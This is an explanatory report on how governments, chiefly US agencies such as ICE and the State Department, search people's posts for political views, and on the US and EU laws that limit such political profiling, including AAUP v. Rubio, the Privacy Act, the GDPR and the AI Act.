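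So far, AI seems to have replaced mostly translation, programming, summarising and routine writing. This can matter a great deal to a small agency that couldn't afford specialists, while a large one may keep its staff and watch more people. The people being watched are so far mostly the same kinds as before. Anthropic found that nearly all the operators in its surveillance chapter were state-aligned and went after communities that their governments had long targeted.

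These cases are also a poor guide to what governments usually do. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It could choose only from users it had caught, so the most skilful officials may be missing. AI companies can also benefit from publishing these cases, which show that their models are powerful and that the companies police how they are used. The cases may still be accurate, but so far only the companies have seen the full conversations.

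Officials who use an American chatbot risk exposure and a ban, but they get a model trained on uncensored text, which Yang found very useful for recognising political content. If they run a model on their own computers, AI companies have no conversations to find. Mali's platform already uses a local model, as did the Chinese police campaign. Anthropic learned about the platform only because the consultant used Claude to build it, and OpenAI learned about the campaign because someone asked its chatbot for help editing the progress reports.

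## 2025 to 2026: United States agencies search the posts of visitors, immigrants and critics

The United States government also searches people's posts for political views, but outsiders can learn more about how. Agencies advertise many of their contracts, journalists publish what they find, and people who believe the government is punishing them for their opinions can make officials testify in court. So far, the evidence mostly shows officials relying on lists, keywords and their own ideas about which opinions are dangerous. There is much less evidence that AI decided anyone's case.

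### Five thousand names from a website

In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed two executive orders, one partly about foreigners who "espouse hateful ideology" and the other about antisemitism. Over the following months, the government revoked visas and arrested students and academics who had protested or written about the war in Gaza. Some had done so long before Trump signed the orders.

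US immigration law lets the government deport noncitizens who endorse terrorism. The government can also deport a noncitizen if the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe that the person's presence would seriously harm foreign policy. The secretary can't base that judgment on lawful beliefs, statements or associations without personally deciding that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake.

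The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025, and the case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, went to trial that July. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) describes in detail how officials chose their targets. The brief is one side's account, but it relies mainly on the judge's findings and officials' sworn testimony.

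In early March 2025, Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), began looking for noncitizens who had joined campus protests. More than 5,000 names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it considers hostile to the United States, Israel or Jews. Others came from Betar U.S., a pro-Israel group. Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case* reports that about ten analysts, some diverted from counterterrorism and cybersecurity, worked through the names. This "Tiger Team" wrote reports on about 200 protesters.

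The reports covered what people had said and whom they associated with. They also repeated unverified allegations by outsiders. Other officials then presented these allegations as fact in letters they sent to the State Department. The letters needed a senior official's approval, and he approved every one he received.

A claim by Canary Mission could therefore appear in an analyst's report, a referral letter and a memo to the Secretary of State. Someone who read all three might think three officials had confirmed it, when they had only copied it from the same website.

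John Armstrong, the most senior official in the State Department's consular bureau, could revoke visas himself, but for permanent residents he wrote recommendations to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Armstrong had no formal training or guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism, so he used his own judgment. He testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state" or demanding that universities divest from it could be grounds for deportation.

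Nobody can calculate the precision of a search like this, because the officials looking for "Hamas sympathizers" never agreed on what the term meant. Even with a perfect reading of every post, a linguist or a language model could not have predicted which ones Armstrong would object to.

### AI's part in the revocations

Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The department used that name itself, and its guidance, according to AAUP, described revoking visas "instantly" when it found students who had supported terrorists.

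However, the process described at the trial depended on a website's list and human analysts. AI may have found other people whose cases never reached this court, but the trial evidence gives little reason to think that a model identified the protesters in this case. The analysts didn't need a model, because volunteers at Canary Mission and elsewhere had already collected the names.

### The ruling and the appeal

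On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young, a Ronald Reagan appointee (Good Morning America, 2025), ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and a law against arbitrary decisions by agencies (*Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, 2025). He found that officials were using immigration statutes in new ways without explaining why. As in Turkey, the statutes were older than the speech, but people could hardly have foreseen how the government would use them.

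In a passage quoted in AAUP's summary of the case, Young found that the aim was "to target a few for speaking out" and frighten others into silence. He didn't find a plan to deport every noncitizen with pro-Palestinian views, which might have caused a major outcry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*. OHCHR had attributed much the same aim of silencing others to some arrests in Crimea.

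In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but refused to issue a broad injunction. Instead, he ordered courts to presume that any change to the immigration status of the two associations' noncitizen members was retaliation unless the government could show a proper reason. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* describes this unusual remedy, which neither side had asked for. The appeals court has suspended the remedy.

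Both sides appealed. The government, which disputes that the court had the power to hear the case, filed its *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) on 29 October. The written arguments were complete by late November, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, the appeals court had not set a date for oral argument. The institute, at Columbia University, represents the associations.

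In August 2026, a second judge, Noël Wise of California, reached a similar conclusion in a case involving Stanford University's student newspaper. Wise found that the government was unconstitutionally silencing critics of Israel and others (Associated Press, *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules*, 2026), and wrote that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take" (Spitalniak, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, 2026).

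The government has used the same legal arguments against other speakers. AAUP mentions noncitizens who criticised social media companies the administration favours, and others who criticised foreign political candidates it supports.

### Five years of usernames

Those cases concern people already in the United States, but many more people have their posts checked when they apply to enter or stay. The table lists the main rules and proposals that US agencies had announced by the end of 2025.

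| Applicants | What they had to provide | What officers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Most visa applicants, since 2019 | Usernames from the past five years | Mainly identity, security and eligibility |
| Students and exchange visitors (from June 2025) and H-1B skilled workers (from December 2025) | The same, with profiles set to public | For students, also hostility to US citizens, culture, government or founding principles |
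| Visitors who don't need a visa | An optional question about social media; a December 2025 proposal would require five years of accounts | Mainly security risks |
| People applying for green cards and other immigration benefits | Varied by form | Antisemitic activity (from April 2025) and "anti-American" views (from August 2025) |

Someone who posts three times a day writes about 5,500 posts in five years, and an officer would need more than seven and a half hours to read them at five seconds each. In practice, officers have to skim, search for keywords or let software choose what they see. All three methods make it easier to find an angry sentence than to notice that the writer later changed their mind.

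Applicants who know that their posts will be searched may delete them or stop writing about politics, but hiding posts can also raise suspicion. In May 2025, during a trial of the checks on people going to Harvard, the State Department told officers that private accounts, or no online presence at all, might be a sign of evasiveness. Having no online presence may not be evasive, since many people avoid social media because they find it boring.

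There is little public evidence that the checks work. In 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) criticised the department's early trials of social media screening because it hadn't defined success. In 2021 White House reviewers rejected a DHS plan for mandatory disclosure because the department hadn't shown that the information would be useful. The reviewers have since approved a nearly identical policy, and the Knight Institute is suing for records that might explain why.

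Officers' findings can stay on file long after an application. DHS announced in 2017 that immigrants' files could contain social media handles and search results. The ACLU heard from worried green card holders and naturalised citizens, according to its article *The Many Problems With the Trump Administration’s Plan*.

### ICE's search for "negative references"

ICE also watches people who aren't applying for anything. In February 2025 The Intercept reported that ICE was looking for a company to monitor threats against its staff, and that the monitoring could also cover people who merely criticised the agency. HigherGov's *Internet Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Monitoring Services* lists the project as a follow-on to an existing contract, so ICE was already paying for some monitoring of this kind.

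In its statement of objectives for the project, ICE wrote that threats to its leaders and staff had increased over the previous two years, and that they had led to attacks on offices and employees' homes. It wanted the contractor to monitor "all social media activities" in real time and provide, among other things:

- psychological profiles of people, and their locations
- face recognition to find the same person on several websites
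- the content of deleted messages and accounts
- daily reports, including the total number of "negative references to ICE"

The contractor was also to examine earlier posts by anyone who made a threat, looking for signs of violence, including "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". This is ordinary retroactive inference, in which a new remark makes old ones look more serious. It could work well on someone who has posted photographs of weapons next to an ICE agent's address, but it would work badly on someone who once expressed sympathy for a protest movement in which a few people threw bottles.

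ICE allowed contractors to read only publicly accessible sources and barred them from breaking through access restrictions or contacting the people they were watching. It also wanted them to find out which websites someone had visited before making a threat, and it's hard to see how they could do that under these rules. The tender's list of platforms included Vine and StumbleUpon, which had both closed by 2018, so at least some of the text was probably copied from an older tender. For both reasons, the tender is better evidence of what ICE wanted than of what any contractor can do.

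The Christian Science Monitor, working with the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, examined a later version of the plan, from May 2025, in *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'* (1 December 2026). The plan named nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky. Contractors were to classify posts as positive, neutral or negative towards ICE and submit reports even on days when they found nothing, as Maxwell (2026) explains in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*.

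### What ICE has bought

Parts of the plan are in use. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports, citing federal contract data, that Amivero, a Virginia company, won the work on 22 September 2025. The order is worth up to $8.19 million over three years and involves an average of about 15 full-time staff.

If all 15 staff read one post every ten seconds for eight hours, they would read 43,200 posts a day, a tiny fraction of what people publish on nine platforms. Software must therefore choose nearly everything they see. ICE's privacy assessment, quoted by YAC News, describes searches built on "threat-based keywords". A search for "shoot" would find people writing about using a camera as well as people writing about shooting an agent, so a lot depends on how the staff handle the results.

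ICE has other projects at earlier stages.

| Project | What ICE wants | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Threat monitoring | Real-time monitoring of nine platforms and daily counts of criticism | Amivero hired in September 2025 |
| Research to support deportations | Staff to find people's addresses, vehicles and associates from social media and databases | Request for information and draft work statement, October 2025 |
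| ERO ONE | About 142 contract analysts to research people and map their relationships | Draft published September 2026; call for bids expected on 10 December |

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* records the October 2025 request for information, which asked companies what they could offer but didn't commit ICE to buying anything. ICE planned "watch floors" staffed at all hours, according to Kiowa County Press' *How ICE’s plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy*.

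ERO ONE would be far bigger than the threat monitoring contract. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE plans intel units in every field office to research immigrants*, say analysts in 24 field offices and three national centres would diagram people's connections. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Is Building a Spy Shop. Here’s the Blueprint*, puts the cost at over $100 million and expects ICE to choose a contractor in early 2027. ERO ONE is meant to support immigration enforcement, not to monitor critics, but the diagrams will include immigrants' friends and colleagues, some of them US citizens.

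ICE had similar tools before 2025. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023) describes GOST, a search platform meant for investigating foreigners that could also pick up information about their American associates. The Brennan Center describes how ICE used social media to track Migrant Justice, a farm workers' rights group in Vermont, and compile files on its members' activities and social circles.

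### Files on critics

ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which normally investigates misconduct by ICE employees, runs the threat monitoring. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that the office had also coordinated much of ICE's campaign against online critics. According to YAC News's summary of the Journal's investigation, contractors compile files on the people they flag. The files include workplaces, Social Security numbers and vehicle registrations where the contractors can find them.

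In June 2026 two ICE agents approached a New York content creator who was working at a polling station and presented a written warning about a post that identified the agent who had shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. According to Maxwell, DHS later alleged that the post had included the agent's home address. The content creator denies this, has not been charged and has requested the evidence. The agents were responding to a real danger to a colleague if the post included the address, but otherwise they were discouraging someone from naming a public employee.

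ICE denies that it keeps a database of protesters. But its former head told Congress in a letter that the agency collects data on people suspected of potentially unlawful activity. Those people could include protesters, as Joffe-Block (2026) points out in *ICE denies having a protester database*. The denial and the letter can both be true, because ICE could hold data on many protesters without keeping a database specifically for them.

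DHS has also sent subpoenas to technology companies to find out who runs anonymous accounts that criticise ICE or report on its movements. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval. A subpoena can also identify someone more reliably than the language models that Lermen and colleagues tested, because the company may have the account holder's email address or phone number. DHS has withdrawn several of these subpoenas after account holders challenged them, so no judge decided whether they were legal.

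The government now faces a First Amendment lawsuit over its efforts to identify its critics. WPS News' *ICE Social Media Surveillance Raises First Amendment Concerns* (2026) and Krištopaitytė's *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (2026) both connect the lawsuit with the wider monitoring programme. Identifying critics and monitoring posts are separate legal issues, though, so a court could forbid ICE to identify a particular critic and still let it read that critic's public posts.

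### Language in federal offices

In April 2025 Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to monitor staff. The software reportedly looked for language hostile to Trump or Musk.

The agency replied that it was considering AI to make administration more efficient, but was not using it with Musk's team to make personnel decisions. This doesn't fully answer the allegation, because software can flag a disloyal message and leave the decision to a manager. But the report described what managers had heard, and nobody has published a flagged message or shown that an employee lost their job over one. The managers' warnings could have made staff more careful even if the software didn't exist.

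### Threats, borders and public posts

The government's best argument for monitoring is that some people threaten its officers. Threats of violence aren't protected speech, and an agency that ignored them would be failing its staff. DHS says death threats against ICE officers have risen by 8,000% since Trump returned to office, and assaults by 1,300%. But YAC News reports that DHS wouldn't give the annual number of death threats, so the 8,000% increase could be from 2 threats to 162, or from 200 to 16,200.

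DHS denies that it conducts mass surveillance or tries to suppress free speech. Officials can also point out that contractors read only public material. According to ICE's privacy assessment, people can avoid collection either by no longer posting or by limiting who can see their posts.

For visas, the government can also argue that countries have wide discretion over whom they admit and that nobody has a right to a US visa. This argument is stronger when the person is applying from abroad than when they already live in the country. The Supreme Court wrote in 1945 that "freedom of speech and of press is accorded aliens residing in this country", a passage that AAUP cites in its brief. One of the main questions in the appeal is how far that protection extends in deportation cases.

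Critics mostly accept that ICE should investigate threats, but object that it collects much more than it needs to. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer who also served under President Joe Biden, told the Monitor that the arrangement "chills First Amendment-protected speech". Lauren Regan, a defence lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Wall Street Journal that the cases she had seen involved rude remarks about ICE and "nothing that comes close to true threats". Regan hasn't seen every case, and DHS hasn't published enough about its investigations for anyone to check whether the ones she has seen are typical.

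The daily count of negative references is the hardest part to defend. It is a poor measure of danger because it would rise after an unpopular raid even if nobody threatened anyone. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Set Up A Social Media Dragnet* (2025) argues that the government shouldn't keep such a tally, even from public posts.

Both left and right have reason to worry about these searches, because a later administration could keep the same contractor and change the keywords. In a 2023 memo, an FBI field office suggested looking for extremists among traditionalist Catholics. The bureau withdrew the memo after it leaked. Working Immigrants' *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025) quotes Canary Mission as saying it investigates "the far-right, far-left and anti-Israel activists". The groups supporting the professors in *AAUP v. Rubio* range from the ACLU to the libertarian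 Cato Institute.

### How much speech the monitoring has stopped

Self-censorship is difficult to measure because researchers can't count posts that people decided not to write. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes noncitizens who withdrew from academic conferences and stayed away from protests. CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules* reports that some international students at Stanford were afraid to speak out. These accounts show that the fear is real, but not how common it is.

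Three trade unions sued in October 2025 over the monitoring of visa holders' social media. They reported that, among surveyed members of the United Auto Workers who knew about the programme, more than 60% said they had changed what they did online, including more than 80% of noncitizens. The union represents many graduate students, who have more reason than most people to worry about their visas. Members who had changed their behaviour may also have been more likely to answer, and the unions had an interest in showing that the monitoring caused harm.

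Older research is more independent, but it concerns different kinds of surveillance. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20% to 30% after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency in June 2013. Reading these articles was legal and carried very little risk. The same year, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff found in an experiment that reminders of government surveillance made many participants less willing to express an unpopular opinion on Facebook.

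Neither study measures how many people have stopped criticising ICE. The effect could be larger now, because someone who reads about agents visiting critics at home has more to fear than a Wikipedia reader did in 2013. But millions of Americans still criticise ICE under their own names, and some people post more when they feel provoked. A better study would follow citizens and noncitizens from before the visa revocations began and compare how much each group wrote about politics afterwards. Researchers would have to collect people's old posts and work out their political views to do it.

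## 1974 to 2026: the laws that limit political profiling

In the United States, an agency that reads people's public posts usually breaks no law until it keeps a file on their politics or punishes them for their views. American law restricts federal files and how officials can force people to reveal information about themselves, but it seldom restricts what someone concludes from a public post. The European Union prohibits almost everyone from processing data that reveal political opinions, with exceptions. Most of the EU's rules don't apply to intelligence agencies, which can often comply with the American ones.

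### The Privacy Act of 1974

Congress passed the Privacy Act after the Watergate scandal and the exposure of COINTELPRO, an FBI programme that spied on and disrupted political groups. It was also worried about how much information computers could store. One clause forbids federal agencies to keep any record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment" unless the person agrees, a statute expressly authorises it, or the record is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity.

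The clause covers public speech, including old speech. In 2004 the FBI wrote a ten-page memo about the editor of Antiwar.com, a news site that had posted a copy of an FBI watch list. The memo described six articles, most about the editor's political views. In it, the FBI also wrongly accused him of planning to hack its website. He had forwarded to the FBI a hacking threat that his site had received. The FBI's San Francisco office declined to investigate because the editor was exercising his right to free speech, but the FBI kept the memo. He learned of it in 2011, after a website published a redacted copy.

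In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, told the FBI to destroy the memo. Its opinion in *Garris v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (published by FindLaw) requires an agency to have a current law enforcement reason for keeping such a record, even if it had a good reason to create it. The court let the FBI keep a second memo, about security at a company's shareholder meeting, which mentioned Antiwar.com only in a list of websites. One reason was that the FBI hadn't filed this memo under the editor's name. That distinction made more sense with paper files, since a computer can search every file for a name.

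The appeals court in Washington, D.C. had taken the opposite view in 1996, ruling that an agency may keep a record that was relevant when it was collected, even if it no longer is. Keeping an old file could therefore be illegal in California even though it was legal in Washington.

It is less clear whether the clause covers an inferred view. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* reports a Ninth Circuit decision that the label "tax protester" didn't describe how a person exercised First Amendment rights. By that reasoning, an agency could perhaps keep the entry "probably opposes the government" if it deleted the posts the entry was based on. That would be strange, because the entry is the part most likely to harm the person, and nobody can check it without the posts.

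Another case is more helpful to people who have been profiled. Applicants for jobs at the Justice Department alleged that an official had searched the web for their political affiliations. They said she printed out evidence of liberal ones and attached it to their applications with a recommendation to reject them. A court allowed their claim to proceed. The department had destroyed the printouts, and an appeals court later ruled that a judge could infer from this that the printouts would have hurt the department's case.

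The clause applies even to the FBI and the CIA, but courts have read its law enforcement exception broadly. One appeals court extended the exception to intelligence and administrative investigations. Another dismissed a claim by a schoolboy whom the FBI had investigated because he wrote to 169 countries for information for an encyclopedia. That court required only that the record be relevant to a lawful investigation.

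The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, according to the definition of an individual reproduced in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Records maintained on individuals* (2004). It therefore excludes the students and visitors whose posts the State Department screens. For permanent residents, the government can argue that immigration law authorises the records, since official guidelines from 1975 give the immigration statute as an example of express authorisation. The Act also doesn't restrict local police or most private companies, and people can't challenge a file they don't know about.

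### Voter lists and federal databases

In many states people register to vote as members of a party, so the state's voter list records their political allegiance and nobody has to infer it. Since May 2025 the Justice Department has demanded full voter lists from nearly every state. The California Secretary of State reports that the demand to California covered party affiliation and voting history, which shows the elections someone voted in but not how they voted.

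EPIC's *Brief for Amicus Curiae The Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), filed in a case about Rhode Island's voter list, argues that the Justice Department's demands for such lists violate the Privacy Act's clause on First Amendment activity. The department says it needs the lists to check that states keep them up to date. EPIC replies that the department has given no reason to suspect Rhode Island of breaking the rules. The Privacy Act argument is stronger for party affiliation than for names and addresses alone, although EPIC maintains that registering to vote is itself political expression. The department's draft agreement with the states would also let it archive the electronic data when it has finished with them.

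A federal court dismissed the case against California. According to the League of Women Voters, which joined the case to defend voters, the court found that the statutes the department relied on didn't entitle it to the sensitive data. The department appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel has heard arguments.

DHS expanded SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, by combining records on millions of Americans from several agencies. On 22 June 2026 a court in Washington ordered the government to dismantle the expanded version, partly because it violated the Privacy Act, as the Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion* explains. A newer lawsuit may test the Act's clause on First Amendment activity more directly. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that DHS secretly keeps records on people who peacefully observe and film its agents.

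### Membership lists and anonymous leaflets

The First Amendment gives some protection to people who want to keep their politics private. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force a civil rights organisation to hand over its members' names. Members whose names had become public earlier had lost jobs and faced threats and violence. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the court sided with a woman Ohio had fined $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. It held that free speech includes the right to publish political opinions anonymously.

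In both cases the state was trying to make people identify themselves or others. A government that identifies a leaflet's author by analysing the writing style doesn't have to force anyone to talk. Alabama might not have needed the NAACP's membership list if it could have seen from phone records who called the organisation's office every week. Courts could still extend the principle to such methods, because the harm to the members would be the same.

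People can also sue if the government punishes them for their opinions, as the professors did in *AAUP v. Rubio*. Suing over surveillance alone is harder. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to reject a challenge to the US Army's files on lawful political activity, because the plaintiffs had shown only that the files' existence discouraged them from speaking. Someone who merely suspects that an agency has profiled them would have the same problem.

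### Location records and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police need a warrant for most searches of private information. Reading a public post doesn't count as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people also lose most of this protection for records they share with a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone companies' records of a person's location over days or months.

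The US Supreme Court extended this protection on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which asks a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. The court held by 6 votes to 3 that obtaining even two hours of location data from Google was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

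The same kind of request could give police a list of everyone at a rally, even one held years ago if the company still has the data. Police now need a valid warrant for this, but the Supreme Court didn't decide whether the one in *Chatrie* was valid. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that lower courts must first consider whether police had good enough grounds for the warrant and made it specific enough. A warrant for everyone near a robbery at least seeks evidence of a crime, but attending a lawful rally isn't a crime.

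Federal agencies have also bought location data from brokers without a warrant, arguing that a purchase isn't a search. Kagan's reasoning may help people who challenge this, since phone users don't knowingly share their movements with the government when they use an app. But police in *Chatrie* used a warrant to get the data from Google, so the case doesn't settle what agencies may buy. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

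### Political opinions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies. Article 9 forbids them from processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and several other sensitive traits. The exceptions include explicit consent, important public interests set out in law, and data that a person has "manifestly made public".

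The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the ban covers inferences. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of partners. The court held that a partner's name was sensitive data because readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. In C-252/21 (2023), a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court added that the ban applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

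The law therefore covers wrong guesses about someone's politics as well as right ones. Austria's postal service, for example, used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people were likely to favour, and Austrian courts treated its guesses as data about political opinions. One man sued because the estimate associated him with a party he found offensive. In C-300/21 (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that people in his position can claim compensation for harm that isn't serious, but must show that they suffered some.

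The court has also read the exception for public data narrowly. It held in C-252/21 that visiting a website, such as a political party's, doesn't make the visitor's interest public. Pressing a "Like" button makes that interest public only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that let an unlimited number of people see the Like. The volunteers' Likes in the 2013 Facebook study were public by default, so they might not have met that test.

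The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In C-446/21 (2024), the court ruled that even if this remark had made his orientation public, it didn't allow Meta to choose advertisements for him using other data about his orientation collected outside its platform. The court also ruled that a social network can't use all the data it holds about a person for advertising without limits on time or type of data. By the same reasoning, a woman who says on television which party she supports doesn't allow others to analyse the rest of her digital history for her political views.

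The court hasn't ruled on whether the exception for data people have made public covers political views inferred from that data. Someone who posts "I voted Green" has clearly made that vote public. But if a language model concludes from a person's posts about heat pumps that they vote Green, the person has published only a view on heating. The exception probably doesn't cover the model's conclusion, given how narrowly the court reads it. Even if the exception applies, whoever uses the post needs a lawful purpose and can't keep the data longer than that purpose requires.

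### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft leaked beforehand would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have removed protection for most inferences. The Commission left this limit out of its formal proposal.

The proposal did narrow the definition of personal data. Information that could identify someone would no longer always have counted as personal, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A company holding thousands of pseudonymous posts could have argued that the GDPR didn't apply because it didn't know who had written them. That argument would already have been weak, since Lermen and colleagues showed a few months later how cheaply a language model can sometimes be used to identify who wrote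 such posts.

On 21 October 2026, EU member states' governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed a negotiating position that rejected the new definition. The position would allow companies to use some sensitive data, with safeguards, to train AI models and to check people's identity biometrically. Companies could train models on other personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest", and people could object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

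Permission to train a model on people's data doesn't include permission to profile them. But the models that Desai and colleagues tested were best at identifying writers in their training data, so training can make profiling easier, and the safeguards will matter a lot.

None of this is law yet, so Article 9 still applies unchanged. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. *Ranking*, published by noyb, the group Schrems founded, counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy.

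### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, religion, race or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. In its 2025 guidelines on the Act's banned uses of AI, the European Commission gives the example of a system that guesses social media users' politics from their photographs to send them political messages.

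The ban doesn't seem to cover a system that guesses the same users' politics from what they write. The guidelines say, in discussing a separate ban on emotion recognition, that written text isn't biometric data, although the rhythm of someone's typing is. A lawyer might argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic too, but that would at most extend the ban to stylometry, and the models in the Reddit study mainly used what people wrote about. An official could therefore use GPT-4o in the same way without breaking this ban, but would probably break data protection law.

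The ban on social scoring could apply to systems that analyse text. It covers systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted. The rating must also lead to bad treatment that is either out of proportion to the behaviour or in a setting unrelated to where the data came from. A housing agency would probably break this rule if it moved tenants down its waiting list because a model gave them low scores for their old political comments. A one-off guess from a single post probably wouldn't count, since it isn't an evaluation over time.

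A third ban covers AI that relies solely on a profile or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts connected to a crime. A version of Turkey's FETÖ-Meter that used AI to predict terrorist offences from good grades and a short engagement would probably break this rule.

On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to the Act. They ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, but keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

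### Police and intelligence agencies in Europe

When police investigate crimes, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. It lets them process data revealing political opinions only when this is strictly necessary and they have appropriate safeguards. A law must also authorise the processing, unless someone's life or other vital interests are at stake or the person concerned has manifestly made the data public. Even when a post is public, police still have to show why they need to know its author's politics. The directive also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on political opinions.

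EU treaties leave national security to the member states. As a result, the GDPR doesn't apply to an intelligence agency's own national security work, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. The Court of Justice limited this freedom in 2020 by ruling that EU law still applies when a government orders phone and internet companies to store or hand over customers' data, even for national security. An agency doesn't need such an order to collect public posts itself.

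The European Convention on Human Rights limits political profiling by protecting private life. In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights considered files that Sweden's security police had kept for decades. One recorded that a man had attended a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967. The court found that Sweden lacked a good enough reason to keep such old information about him, though it accepted a file on bomb threats against another applicant.

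The court reached a similar conclusion about the police in *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019). British officers had kept notes in a "domestic extremism" database on an elderly peace campaigner's attendance at demonstrations, although he had no criminal record. The demonstrations were public, but the court held that information about political opinions deserves extra protection and that the police had kept it without adequate safeguards. Both applicants had found out about at least part of their files, which most people with files like these never do.

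### One post and four readers

Suppose someone wrote under a pseudonym in 2016 that the governing party was corrupt. In 2026 a reader uses a language model to link the post to a named person and concludes that this person opposes the government. The table covers the case where the author is a citizen of the country and hasn't consented.

| Reader | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
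| Private employer | Almost certainly illegal | Usually legal, but some states restrict what the employer may do next |
| Data broker | Almost certainly illegal | Usually legal |
| Police force | Legal only if strictly necessary | Usually legal to read and infer; federal police need a reason to keep a record |
| Intelligence agency | Depends on national law and the human rights convention | Legal if relevant to an authorised investigation |

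The EU employer would have trouble relying on the exception for public data. The author published the criticism without revealing that they wrote it, so the named person's opinion was never manifestly public. Consent wouldn't help much either, because workers and job applicants can rarely refuse freely.

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't bind private employers in the United States. California, New York and some other states protect certain political activities outside work. The post's age could help if the employer hires a screening company, because federal law generally stops such companies from reporting adverse information more than seven years old. That limit doesn't cover criminal convictions or jobs that pay $75,000 or more, and it doesn't apply to employers who do the search themselves.

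In the EU, the data broker would face the same ban as the Austrian postal service did. In the United States, no general federal law forbids selling a guess about someone's politics. About 20 states have broad privacy laws, but these usually exempt publicly available information. Even California's list of sensitive data, which includes religious beliefs and union membership, leaves out political opinions.

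European police would have to explain why it was strictly necessary to identify who wrote a post alleging corruption. They might be able to if the post showed knowledge of a crime, but not if it only showed dislike of the governing party. American police need no such reason to read the post or run the model. If they instead demand the author's details from the website, an author who learns of the demand in time can ask a court to protect their anonymity. Using the model avoids that court challenge, but it may give the police the wrong name.

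The intelligence agency has the most freedom in both Europe and the United States. In Europe, the author could cite the Swedish case to argue that a ten-year-old opinion is no reason to keep a file. An American could rely on the Privacy Act, but the agency would probably reply that the record was relevant to an intelligence investigation. A foreigner couldn't use the Act.

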